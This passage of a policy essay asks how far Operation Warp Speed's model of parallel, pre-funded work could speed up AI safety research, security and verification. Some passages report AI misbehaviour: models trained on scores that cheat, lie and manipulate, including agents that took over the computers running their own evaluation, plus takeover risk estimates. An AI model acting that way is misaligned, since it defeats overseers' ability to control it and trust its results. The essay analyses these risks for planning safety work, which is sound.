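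D'Souza and colleagues add two useful tests. The ordinary market must be inadequate, and a late solution must be worth much less than an early one. Without that urgency, they argue, a government does better to pay for one idea at a time. They think a treatment for Alzheimer's disease fails these tests because it would earn enormous profits without help and much of the basic science is unfinished. Alex Azar, the former health secretary, also rejected a Warp Speed for Alzheimer's in Statecraft's *How to Replicate Operation Warp Speed*. Robertson and Wu rule out curing cancer because it is many diseases, and they think parts of climate policy are too divisive.

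History gives some support to the condition about basic research. During the Second World War, an American commission developed a licensed flu vaccine in under two years, building on work from the 1930s. Crash programmes against anthrax and other poorly understood pathogens failed in the 1940s. The Strategic Defense Initiative, an attempt to build a missile shield in space, also had money and a clear goal but never produced a working shield. D'Souza and colleagues put its cost at $63 billion in 2023 dollars, three times that of Operation Warp Speed.

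Ahuja and colleagues warned against paying only for success when several candidates are needed. Suppose two companies must each spend $1 billion, and one has a 50 percent chance of success and the other 10 percent. The weaker candidate's company will take part only if it would receive at least $10 billion for succeeding. If the government must offer both companies that price, its expected payment is $6 billion, whereas funding both attempts directly would cost $2 billion. They therefore recommended covering about 85 percent of costs in advance and tying the rest to delivery.

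### Project NextGen

The closest thing to a repeat was Project NextGen, which the Biden administration launched in April 2023 with $5 billion. It aimed to develop COVID-19 vaccines and treatments that last longer, cover more variants or block infection in the nose and throat. Two of the agencies behind Operation Warp Speed, BARDA and the NIH's allergy and infectious disease institute, ran it. They used similar contracts and knew far more about the virus, but had much less urgency.

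One of its trials compares a vaccine pill made by Vaxart with an approved mRNA injection. According to Vaxart (2026), BARDA ordered a partial termination on 5 August 2025 that cut enrolment by about half, but total funding later fell by only about a quarter, or $116 million, to $345 million. In June 2026 the government released $29 million to finish the trial and analyse the data. Vaxart expects results from the main group of 5,085 people in the first half of 2027, four years after the project began.

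Results from the first 400 participants show why such a trial is slow. Vaxart (2026) reported in July that 33 people in the pill group and 30 in the injection group had symptomatic COVID-19 over 12 months, with no serious side effects linked to either vaccine. By a rough calculation, these counts are compatible with anything from 30 percent fewer cases in the pill group to 70 percent more. Pfizer's 2020 trial could compare a vaccine with a placebo, and 170 cases were enough to show that the vaccine worked. Telling two working vaccines apart takes many more cases, and paying factories early does not make those cases accumulate faster.

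Research has continued outside the project, though much of it is at an early stage. In October 2026, Bastian's tracker, *New NextGen Covid Vaccine Trials in Europe and the US* (2026), listed a new American phase 1 trial of a vaccine against many coronaviruses, along with seven reports of laboratory and animal work.

### The mRNA cancellations of 2025

On the day BARDA cut the Vaxart trial, HHS announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against upper-airway infections such as COVID-19 and flu. The vaccines do lose much of their ability to prevent mild infection within months, but that is a weak reason to stop developing a platform that protected strongly against severe disease and whose main advantage in a pandemic is speed.

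The cancelled projects were worth about one and a half times the $337 million that Lalani and colleagues traced to mRNA vaccines before 2020. The loss will not show until a new virus appears, when developers may have to do work that could have been finished beforehand. Nobody can say how many months that would add to development.

The cuts seem to have lasted. BARDA's revised contract with Vaxart in June 2026 kept the smaller trial, and there is little sign of a federal return to mRNA vaccines. Companies have carried on with their own products. Moderna won European approval for the first combined flu and COVID-19 vaccine, according to Bastian (2026), in *The Race For Combined Flu-Covid Vaccine & NextGen Vax News*. Companies have much less reason to prepare a vaccine for a virus that may never spread than to develop one they can sell every winter.

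### A vaccine in 100 days

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccines against epidemic diseases, aims to have a vaccine ready for its first authorization within 100 days of the discovery of a new pandemic virus. In 2020, Britain's regulator was the first to authorize a vaccine based on phase 3 results, 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published.

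The 100-day target is impossible under the FDA's 2020 rules. Pfizer's dose interval and safety follow-up alone took 82 days, which would leave 18 days to design the vaccine, run the early trials, recruit volunteers and review the data. Moderna needed 63 days to get from a final design to the first injection. CEPI therefore plans to do many of the sequential steps in advance, by testing prototype vaccines against each family of viruses, preparing trial sites and learning which immune responses predict protection. Regulators would also have to authorize the first doses for people at high risk on less evidence than they required in 2020.

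In February 2025, researchers in Uganda began vaccinating people in a trial four days after the government declared an Ebola outbreak. They could start that quickly because they already had doses of a candidate vaccine in the country. The outbreak was small and soon ended, so there were too few cases to show whether the vaccine worked. As of late 2026, nobody has had to meet the 100-day target for a new pandemic virus.

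Keeping such preparation funded between emergencies is harder than starting a crash programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *Pandemic Readiness Requires Bold Federal Financing for Vaccines* reports that the US government let its monkeypox vaccine stockpile expire without replacing it while investing in a new vaccine with a longer shelf life, and the country was poorly prepared when an outbreak came. Senators from both parties urged the Biden administration to set up a "2.0" version of Operation Warp Speed. American Affairs presents the programme as a model for industrial policy, in which guaranteed contracts sustain demand. D'Souza and colleagues doubt that its intensity could last. In their account, the operation returned to ordinary bureaucracy soon after Slaoui left and was slow to respond to new variants.

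## Which parts of an AI safety response can be done in parallel

Robertson and Wu's two conditions for repeating Operation Warp Speed were an urgent, specific goal and finished basic research. Some researchers want a similar programme for the risks of advanced AI because they worry that companies will build systems more capable than people at most kinds of work before anyone knows how to control them or stop criminals and hostile governments from misusing them. The goal is urgent but less specific than a vaccine, and much of the basic research is unfinished.

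How far money could shorten the wait for safeguards depends on how much of the work can be done in parallel. Teams can split up *parallel work* or start it early, so spending more gets it done sooner. *Serial work* cannot start until earlier work is finished, however much anyone spends.

### Six parts of a response

Operation Warp Speed centred on one kind of product, but a response to AI risk has at least six parts. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Testers check whether a new model can do dangerous things, such as helping someone build a weapon. Security staff protect the model's files, because anyone who copies them has the model. Engineers design ways for governments to check that others are keeping an agreement to limit AI development. Others strengthen what an attacker using AI would target, such as software and public health.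 Legislators write the rules.

| Part | Could overlap or start early | Has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Experiments on today's models, computing equipment, training of new researchers | Ideas that build on earlier ideas, and experiments on models that do not exist yet |
| Tests of dangerous capability | Writing the tests, hiring testers, practising on weaker models | Testing the finished model |
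| Security for model files | Secure buildings, staff checks, practice break-ins | Repairing the weaknesses that each practice break-in exposes |
| Technology to verify agreements | Several rival devices and inspection methods at once | Negotiation, then installation in other countries |
| Protection against AI-aided attacks | Software repairs, protective equipment, vaccine platforms | Adoption by thousands of separate organisations, and defences against attacks nobody foresaw |
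| Law | Drafting, technical standards, hiring for a regulator | Votes, consultations and court rulings |

The break-even rule is easiest to apply to security for model files. A vaccine factory may be useless if the vaccine fails, but a developer will want its files protected in nearly every future, so little of the money is at risk. The developer has to do this work before it has a trained model, because nobody can recover a file once a thief has copied it. A developer that leaves security until after training must either delay using the model or run it unprotected.

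Testing a finished model is the step most like the FDA's safety follow-up, because testers need time with the model itself. They could prepare by testing the intermediate versions produced during training, much as the FDA read manufacturing details before the vaccine trials ended. Results from an early version may not hold for the final one, so some testing would always remain at the end.

How well verification technology works may depend on how easily better algorithms can replace computing power, which nobody controls. In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought the world would be safer if powerful AI needed enormous amounts of computing that clever programming could not easily replace. Few organisations could then afford to build such systems, others would know who they were, and they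 could reach an agreement with monitoring and enforcement. If better algorithms can replace computing power, a device that monitors computer chips will miss some developers. Governments can't tell which case they will face, so they have a reason to fund several methods at once.

Some of the people these tools would monitor want them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported a statement signed by staff at the major Western AI companies, including chief scientists and co-founders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It asks the US government to support an international effort on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Engineers could build most of these tools before any government had agreed to use them. If the talks failed, the money spent on the tools would be lost, as it was on vaccines that Americans hardly used.

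Defending against cyberattacks would probably run into the same problem that vaccination clinics had in January 2021. Engineers can write a software patch centrally, but each hospital, bank and water company has to install it, and many have few staff to spare.

Nearly all the steps in making law have to happen one after another, but they can be done in advance at little expense. In 2020 officials could put vaccine companies at the front of the queue for supplies because Congress had passed the Defense Production Act 70 years earlier. Rules written in a hurry did less well, such as Biden's short-lived vaccination rule for large companies.

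Alignment research is the hardest part to classify because it contains very different kinds of work. In the 2019 interview, Christiano divided it into three kinds. Theorists look for an approach that would still work for very powerful systems. Experimenters study people, for instance to find out whether a human judge can tell which of two AI debaters is right. Engineers try the ideas on real models. He thought it was hard to spend money on theory, beyond supporting people with a talent for it. It is easier to spend money on the other two kinds. He also wanted standing teams with the equipment and experience to build the best idea into the newest models, whatever it turned out to be. These teams would play the role that vaccine platforms played in 2020.

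### How much alignment research is serial

The claim that safety research is harder to divide than other AI research goes back at least to Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (FAI, or "friendly AI", is AI that is safe for people.) According to the summary in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, he reasoned that safety depends more on insights that build on one another, while unsafe AI gains more from computing power. Faster economic growth puts more people and machines to work at once, so it would help unsafe AI more. He based this on judgement rather than measurement. In the comments under the post, a defender of the argument gave the point about insights odds of only two to one to four to one and admitted that it was the argument's main weakness.

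Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, illustrated the idea with a toy model in 2022. In it, aligning a highly capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. He thought 1,800 people over ten years was more realistic, with a tenth of them doing the job properly half the time. The other 100 person-years come in four blocks of 25 consecutive years each.

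Four people could work on the four blocks in parallel, but nobody could finish any block sooner, so the critical path is 25 years long. With 184 competent people, the divisible research would take five years and the four blocks would take another 20. Soares concluded that if dangerous AI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if that research also completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work.

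He placed real research along the same scale. Many people can study the behavior of current models at once, so that work is easy to divide, but developing the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals is hard to divide. His examples of such conceptual work were Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thought needed somebody to withdraw for years and rethink the subject. He also thought a field sometimes has to train a new generation in a half-right framework before anyone can move beyond it.

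The argument depends on the blocks taking 25 years, a length Soares made up. He said his real view was more complicated than the model. If the blocks took five years, money and more people would matter a lot. Some historical examples support him, but engineers have also made very fast progress in wartime, when governments put many teams on a problem at once. One reply is that engineers speed up like that only after someone has worked out what kind of solution to build, which is close to Robertson and Wu's condition that the basic research should be finished.

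Readers raised two better objections. First, nobody knows beforehand which questions belong to the slow blocks, and cheap parallel experiments may be the quickest way to find out. Second, the field may not need a complete theory. If rough methods are good enough for each generation of models, safe models from one generation can help researchers with the next. That works only while the methods stay ahead of the models, which might require developers to agree to wait.

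Soares later remarked that alignment researchers don't seem to stack, meaning that adding more of them helps little, because each strong researcher tends to pursue their own approach. In another toy model, he supposed that every approach would succeed, but only after 30 years of study. Ten researchers working for three years would put in 30 years of effort in total but finish nothing, because each would be only a tenth of the way through a different approach.

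Some approaches to AI safety research are probably much faster than others, so trying many at once makes sense for the same reason that funding a portfolio of vaccines did. Suppose each approach has a 10 percent chance of succeeding within five years. With ten independent approaches, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent, and with 30 it is 96 percent. These figures hold only if the approaches are independent, and researchers who read the same papers may all be wrong in the same way. Even a successful search could still take five years.

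Adding people may also help by making productive partnerships more likely. One commenter with experience of academic work guessed that only one in 200 to 1,000 pairs of competent researchers has both a similar view of a new problem and the rapport to make each other more productive. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, so a good match among them is unlikely. Fifty form 1,225 pairs, which would include about one to six good ones. If the guess is roughly right, researchers in a small field could seem unable to make each other more productive simply because there are too few of them.

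The forum thread *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* cites a podcast in which Christiano appears to reject the claim. In the 2019 interview, he addressed it only indirectly, when Wiblin asked whether people should be pleased if all AI work, including safety, went 20 percent faster. Christiano thought it would make little difference to alignment, because everything would happen earlier. But the question assumed that both kinds of work speed up in proportion, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. Christiano also agreed that some research favours safety more than other research, and that people who care about the long term should be choosy about what they work on. He was less worried than Soares about speeding AI up, but his answer is weak evidence on how well safety work can be done in parallel.

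*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, makes a more recent argument that applies to all kinds of research. A factory can always double its output by doubling its workers, machines and land, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing. Extra researchers therefore help only if somebody can split the problem into different useful tasks and combine the results.

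Trammell uses "parallelization technology" to mean the methods for dividing research work and combining the results. He argues that effective research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, this technology or the raw inputs (people, computers and money). If a field has 1,000 researchers but its methods can coordinate only 200, it gets the work of 200. Hiring another 1,000 would change nothing, while a method that coordinates 400 would double its output. He thinks raw inputs have usually been scarcer, so a shortage of researchers explains most slow progress in the past. If that also holds for AI safety, more money could still add a lot of research effort. He does not estimate where the limit on parallel work lies, and says hardly anyone has studied it.

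### The value of ten or a hundred times the money

A simple formula shows how the serial part limits a programme. Suppose that

duration = S + P / k^0.5

where S is the number of months of serial work, P is the number of months that the parallel work would take on an ordinary budget, and k is the multiple of that budget a government spends. The exponent of 0.5 is an assumption. It means that four times the money only doubles the speed of the parallel work, because some teams duplicate one another and others spend their time coordinating.

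Take 12 serial months and 24 parallel months, with an ordinary budget of $100 million. All of these numbers are invented.

| Multiple of budget | Parallel work (months) | Whole response (months) | Cost of each further month saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0 | 36.0 | n/a |
| 2 | 17.0 | 29.0 | $14 million |
| 4 | 12.0 | 24.0 | $40 million |
| 10 | 7.6 | 19.6 | $136 million |
| 100 | 2.4 | 14.4 | $1.7 billion |

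Spending ten times as much cuts three years to about 20 months, and spending a hundred times as much cuts it to a little over 14. The cost of each further month saved rises steeply, as Peck and Scherer said it would for weapons. Even $1.7 billion for a month would be cheap at the values economists put on a month of the pandemic, and the same would be true of a month gained against a comparable AI disaster. A government would run out of useful things to buy long before the price of a month became unreasonable.

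The result depends heavily on the split between S and P. With 24 serial months and 12 parallel ones, the ordinary programme still takes 36 months, but ten times the money only cuts that to almost 28. The exponent matters too. If doubling the budget doubled the speed, ten times the money would bring the original example down to 14.4 months, and with an exponent of 0.25 it would take 25.5. The formula also implies that enough money can always shrink the time for parallel work towards zero, which is the feature Trammell objects to. If coordination problems meant that spending beyond ten times the budget didn't help, a hundred times the budget would still leave the response at 19.6 months.

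Shortening the serial work often saves more time than increasing the budget. If earlier research had already done half of the serial work, ten times the budget would finish the job in 13.6 months, sooner than a hundred times the budget with the full 12 serial months. Vaccine developers had this kind of head start from earlier research in 2020.

The formula also assumes that one kind of work must finish before the other starts. If they can run at the same time, the response takes only as long as the longer one. Four times the budget shortens the parallel work to 12 months, the same as the serial work, so the whole response takes a year. That is faster than doing them in sequence with a hundred times the budget. Like fitting out a vaccine factory during the trial, this approach risks wasted work, because some of the experiments will turn out to rest on ideas that the theorists later drop.

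### AI agents as extra researchers

The largest increase in research labour may come from AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. A company that can run a million copies of a capable agent has far more researchers than any government could hire. Trammell expects copies to be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and experiment logs. He cites Anthropic's agent teams, which let a project use more computing at once by dividing the work among many agents. Switching from human to machine researchers could therefore bring a large, one-time increase in how much research can be done in parallel.

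Trammell gives two reasons why the rise would still have a limit. First, some computations have to wait for the results of others, so a training run has a minimum length that extra chips don't reduce. More computing lets a company run more experiments at once, but only faster chips or similar advances make each one shorter. Second, the agents have to produce different plans. Copies of a single model tend to share its mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Vaccines on one platform had the same weakness. A safety programme staffed by agents might do well to pay for models from several companies, even if one model is clearly the best.

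Trammell proposes an experiment to find the limit. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measure progress over a fixed time. They could see when extra agents begin to repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools move that point. The experiment would be most informative about problems with a measurable score. Much of alignment research has none, so the results might overstate how well agents would do there.

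Checking the agents' work may limit progress more than producing it. In the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI risk, Paul Christiano argued in 2026 that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. Such an agent working on alignment might produce wrong results that look good to the people grading them, so people would have to check everything that mattered. If a human team spends a fifth of its time on checking, agents that did everything else instantly would make the team only five times faster.

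Christiano expects AI to automate AI research as it has already begun to automate mathematics. A mathematician can often check a proof much faster than find it, and a computer can check some proofs completely. Capabilities researchers also get quick feedback, because they can measure whether a model scores higher. Feedback on safety is slower and less reliable. In the talk *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, Lermen predicts, partly for this reason, that automated research will speed up capabilities more than alignment, and that human oversight will break down as the number of agents grows. If he is right, a government could pay for agents to do safety research and still see the gap between capabilities and alignment widen.

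Agents might, however, shorten the serial work itself, which human recruits cannot do. Trammell notes that each copy of an AI may improve as a researcher, and faster than people do. Christiano expects agents that think much faster than humans. An agent that did theoretical work at ten times human speed would turn one of Soares's 25-year blocks into two and a half years. This is the strongest reason to think Soares's model is too pessimistic. But it relies on systems capable of original theory, which are likely to be close to the ones people fear. A programme that waits for them would be doing its most important research in the last months available.

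### Three differences from 2020

Vaccine developers knew that their target was the spike protein. Parts of an AI response have targets nearly as clear, such as keeping model files from thieves and testing whether a model can help make a weapon. Alignment has no agreed target. Christiano, a leading researcher, said in 2019 that he had once thought a safe AI would need to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. He had come to think it needed only to respect people's short-term preferences well enough for them to stay in control and correct its course. A government that had built the equivalent of a factory for the first goal would have had to refit it for the second.

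A portfolio is the natural response, and researchers are already trying one on a small scale. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) in an interview recorded in June that his new nonprofit was backing a range of neglected research ideas. He thought the AI companies' plans for controlling very capable systems might work, but said nobody had a strong argument that they would. Operation Warp Speed's officials could at least say what success would look like for each of their six vaccine candidates.

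Counting infections in a trial could also show that a vaccine worked, and most of the people who later received it resembled the trial's participants. No comparable trial exists for AI safety. The failure that matters most might happen once, in a situation no tester had thought of. In adversarial testing, testers search for situations that make a system fail, but they won't think of everything, which Christiano called a fundamental limitation of the method. Repeating tests gives little assurance either, because to be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million uses without a failure, all resembling the situations that matter. Irving expects models' behaviour to change in a crucial way as they pass human intelligence, so good results from weaker models may not carry over.

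Experience can still show that a system is unsafe. Christiano pointed to a 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation, during an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought the agents had acted almost as they would in an attempted takeover, except that they did not treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control. Such incidents are the closest thing AI researchers have to the severe cases in a placebo group. They are valuable because they reveal failures that fall short of a catastrophe, but their absence would do little to show that a system is safe.

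The results of some other parts are much easier to check. A company can hire specialists to break into its systems and count how often they succeed. Engineers can test whether a verification device detects a hidden training run. A government could pay for this work by result, as the US government did with Pfizer.

The third difference is that vaccine research did not make the virus spread faster. The Delta variant did spread more easily, but it arose because the virus was infecting millions of people, not because of vaccine trials. AI safety research can speed up AI. While working on safety, Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method became one of the techniques that made ChatGPT possible. Soares rejects the defence that such work is good on balance as long as it advances alignment more than capabilities.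 In his model, the alignment progress does not make up for the lost time, because the progress is usually of the divisible kind while the time comes out of the 25-year blocks.

He is right if the serial work would take longer than the time available, and much less right otherwise. In the worked example, ten times the money saves more than 16 months, so the programme would still gain ten months even if the extra research brought dangerous AI six months closer. Faster progress also has a small advantage, because more capable models give safety researchers better subjects to study, much as high infection rates made the vaccine trials quicker in 2020. Christiano thought in 2019 that faster AI progress early on might make later progress steadier, since companies would already be using most of the available computing power.

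Estimates of the time available have become very short. Christiano said in 2019 that the previous year had brought no big surprises in AI. In the 2026 lectures he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and some risk within six to 12 months. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth and people could not stop them. Irving expected AI far beyond human ability in roughly two to three years. According to the statement Clark reported, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. These are the opinions of people close to the field, and Christiano said that no model or historical comparison can put a number on the risk. The statement's signatories may also have mixed motives for describing their own products as so powerful.

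The formula shows how much depends on whether they are right. If 12 months of work must be done serially, and the rest could run in parallel but would take 24 months in sequence, a government would need the following budgets to finish in time.

| Months until the threat arrives | Multiple of the ordinary budget needed |
|---|---|
| 36 | 1 |
| 24 | 4 |
| 18 | 16 |
| 15 | 64 |
| 12 | No amount is enough |

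If the threat were 18 months away and a programme with 16 times the ordinary budget brought it three months closer, the government would need 64 times the ordinary budget instead. If 25 years of the work had to be done serially, as in Soares's numbers, no budget would meet any of these dates.

Trammell's limit applies to the companies' research as well, which is one reason to hope for more time. Automated researchers improve AI, and better AI means more researchers, so progress could feed on itself. He describes three cases. If the technology for dividing research improves as fast as the number of researchers grows, progress accelerates as the usual models predict. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI itself, progress accelerates less sharply. If it only keeps up with ordinary growth, automation may raise the speed of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.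 Nobody yet knows which case applies, and in all three AI could still advance much faster than it does now.

Slowing AI development would allow more time for every part of the response, including the serial parts that money can't shorten. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later if they need to. In 2020, governments similarly closed businesses and asked people to stay apart while the vaccine trials ran. Those measures were expensive and unpopular, but governments could take them without knowing which vaccine would work.

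## Judging proposals to buy time for AI safety

The vaccine programme raised four questions in 2020 that also apply to proposals to speed up AI safety. What would somebody pay for before knowing whether it is needed? Which steps would still have to happen in order? Who would put the result into use? Who would have to accept it? Operation Warp Speed's officials had good answers to the first two questions, but they left use and acceptance largely to the states and the public, and the country lost weeks at those stages.

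A proposal that borrows the programme's name may have an aim other than buying time for safety. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye asked the US government to set goals and tests, coordinate computing power and fund a few ambitious projects. The goal was an automated AI researcher that could fit ten years of progress into one, which he was certain the country could have within a year. He also wanted the government to protect AI companies from foreign spies, which would help with safety. The rest of his plan would make the hazards of advanced AI arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare for them.

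### Security for model files

The Institute for Progress's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) applies the idea of spending early to the problem of AI model theft. Level 5 is the top of a scale of protection on which level 2 stops professional thieves looking for an easy target. It is meant to stop the most capable governments. According to the institute, no existing facility could both run the most advanced AI systems and defend them against such a government.

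The institute proposed a national effort of two to three years, led from the White House, covering software, hardware, staff checks, buildings and practice attacks. The government would develop the tools now and decide later whether anyone had to use them. Little of the money would be wasted whatever happened. Without the effort, the country would be years away from this protection if it suddenly needed it.

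The buildings take longest. The Institute for Progress wanted a feasibility study, then small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train them, and then full-scale sites costing tens of billions of dollars. The institute's broader set of proposals from August 2026, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), cites RAND estimates of $37 million to $50 million for a proof-of-concept secure data centre and $277 million to $345 million for a larger one. A government willing to risk the smaller amount could build the pilot during the feasibility study.

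Getting electricity could determine how soon the full-scale sites are ready. According to the same report, a new transmission line takes about ten years on average to plan, permit and build. The institute attributes the delay to policy, which Congress could change, but a government that waited for the pilot before applying for a grid connection would probably wait years for power.

Companies have too little reason to buy time for AI safety themselves. A foreign government might hide a weakness in a model to exploit in a war, and the developer's profits would not suffer in the meantime. A company that spends heavily on security also falls behind rivals that do not. Vaccine makers in 2020 likewise bore little of the harm caused by delay.

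### Tools for checking an agreement

The Institute for Progress describes four kinds of tool for checking whether governments or companies are keeping an agreement to limit AI development. Power meters in a data centre could show what sort of work the chips are doing. Secure components in the chips could confirm owners' claims about how the chips are used. Inspectors could rerun a small sample of the work to see whether the results match. A trusted AI system could read confidential records, report only whether a breach had occurred, and then erase its memory.

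None of these is ready, and by an optimistic count barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side. The price of equipment also holds them back. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and a good test cluster perhaps tens of millions. More money could therefore shorten this work considerably. The institute proposes a consortium of government, companies and philanthropists to share test equipment and fund teams. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing AI, would help lead it.

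The consortium would also offer prizes. A prize costs little if nobody wins, but it excludes teams that cannot pay for their own work, the same weakness that Ahuja and colleagues found in paying only for successful vaccines. To address this, the institute proposes a larger contest in which selected teams receive a budget and a small cluster of chips. The teams would sign mock agreements and win money for cheating without being caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. This would test the tools against people trying to defeat them, which an inventor's own laboratory trial cannot do.

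Each round of attack and repair has to follow the one before, and a complete data centre built around the tools would come after several rounds. Then two governments have to agree on which devices to trust. In case a deal comes before this work is finished, the report recommends that intelligence agencies improve their own monitoring of foreign data centres.

If the two governments never reached a deal, companies could still use the tools among themselves, for example to prove that none of them had trained a model on dangerous virology data.

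The same report covers defences that would be useful whatever happens to AI policy. One project would give people who maintain important software AI tools and free computing power to find and repair flaws. Another would use AI to rewrite hundreds of millions of lines of old code in a language that prevents whole classes of error. Both fix the original software, so fewer people have to do the difficult work, but each user still has to install the new version.

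The repair and rewriting projects might help against later models, but they are too slow for the threat that the institute uses to justify them. The US government restricted the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos because it was so good at hacking. The institute estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to use models as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, which left about four months to prepare. The repair project would take three years, and the rewriting would run until about 2030.

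### Alignment research and the Resolution grant

In July 2026 the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant up to then, to Geoffrey Irving's new nonprofit, Resolution. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. The money pays for computing and for researchers, at salaries well above the nonprofit norm. Resolution plans to use AI to help with theory and to run small and medium experiments, but no large training runs.

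The conditions concern whether Resolution can use the money, not whether it solves anything. That is sensible, because a funder cannot set a milestone for a theory nobody has thought of. Coefficient Giving may spend the whole sum without getting a usable method. But Resolution also counts evidence of why alignment is hard as a useful result, and that evidence could change what governments do.

Deciding on the grant took six weeks from the first conversation. Another grant, $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman found an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety, took 12 days. The median vaccine agreement in 2020 took 54 days. Recruitment, not contracting, now delays this work. The head of the programme writes in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that staff time is the main limit on its impact. Organisations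 also need time to hire and plan, so money received now is worth more to them than money in two years.

Hiring does not shorten the hardest serial step in experimental work, which is waiting for the models that researchers want to study. Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) proposed that the government spend several billion dollars training models far more powerful than companies could afford, in data centres cut off from outside networks, to learn years in advance what such models would do. The government would also compel the leading companies to disclose their plans, share safety research and train their riskiest models in these facilities.

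Hammond's plan would give researchers early access to dangerous systems, but it would also create those systems early, so the secure buildings would have to come first. The 2025 security proposal shows that the country was still years from having them. Staying years ahead of companies would also probably cost much more than the several billion dollars Hammond assumed, because companies have since scaled up their training. A single run in 2030 could need 4 to 14 gigawatts of power, according to a projection cited by the Institute for Progress. The plan also needed companies to accept compulsion, whereas in 2020 Pfizer could turn down development money and still sell its vaccine.

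### Engineered pathogens, the closest match to 2020

In October 2026, Jeff Coller, a professor of RNA biology at Johns Hopkins University, called for a permanent Operation Warp Speed to defend against AI-designed pathogens. He pointed to researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute who had used AI to design hundreds of virus genomes. Sixteen of the genomes produced working viruses, though these infect only bacteria.

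The four questions are easier to answer here than for any other AI risk. The government would pay in advance for several vaccine platforms and for factories that stay open permanently. Trials would still run in sequence. As in 2021, clinics and pharmacies would deliver the vaccines, and the public would have to accept them. Unlike in 2020, the program might sit unused for decades, and Congress would have to keep paying for it.

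Coller argues that the 100-day target for new vaccines suits natural outbreaks, which begin in one place. An attacker could release an engineered virus in many places, and sick patients might be the first warning. He expects that within a few years AI will design a countermeasure in hours. That would save little time for a virus like the one in 2020, because scientists settled Moderna's design in two days and public vaccination began 336 days later. Faster design would help more against an unfamiliar kind of virus. The larger time savings would have to come from trials, production and the amount of evidence regulators require.

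Coller's proposal for a yearly test is more useful. The government would give the program a made-up viral genome, start the clock and publish how long it took to produce a countermeasure. The test could not show whether a vaccine protects people, but it would reveal slow steps while there was time to fix them and give later evaluators the baseline that Operation Warp Speed never had. Coller co-founded an industry group, the Alliance for mRNA Medicines, whose members would presumably benefit from the spending, though his argument does not depend on mRNA.

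The Institute for Progress gives a reason why money matters especially here. Attackers mainly lack knowledge, which AI can supply, and defenders mainly lack factories and supplies, which AI supplies much less easily. The institute accepts that the danger is uncertain, since a measurement from mid-2025 found no significant help to novices. It recommends:

- $80 million a year for an early-warning system that looks for unknown pathogens in wastewater and travellers
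- factories kept ready to make countermeasures
- a stockpile of respirators
- a promise by BARDA to buy antivirals that work against many viruses
- large trials of air-cleaning technology

Respirators and clean air protect people from viruses nobody has identified yet, so the serial work on them can be finished before an outbreak begins.

Suppose a standing program would deliver a vaccine three months sooner, and a pandemic like COVID-19 has a 2 percent chance of starting in any year. If each month saved is worth $42 billion, the lower of the values used for the United States, the program would be worth roughly $2.5 billion a year. The 2 percent is invented, but at a quarter of that chance the program would still be worth more than $600 million a year.

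### How the sums compare

| Spending or proposal | Amount |
|---|---|
| Operation Warp Speed, committed by the end of 2020 | $13 billion |
| Manhattan Project, in today's money | $24 billion |
| Hammond's AI safety project | Several billion dollars |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety, 2024 | $168 million |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety, 2025 | $351 million |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety, 2026 | On track for over $1 billion |
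| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity, 2026 so far | Over $150 million |
| Resolution grant | $160 million |
| Proposed yearly budget for CAISI | At least $84 million |
| Britain's Alignment Project | £27 million |

Governments spend little on alignment research. The Alignment Project, a British programme, funds researchers around the world. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the programme's total funding, from several partners, at £27 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million contribution to the programme. In April 2020 the US government promised Moderna alone more than ten times the programme's total.

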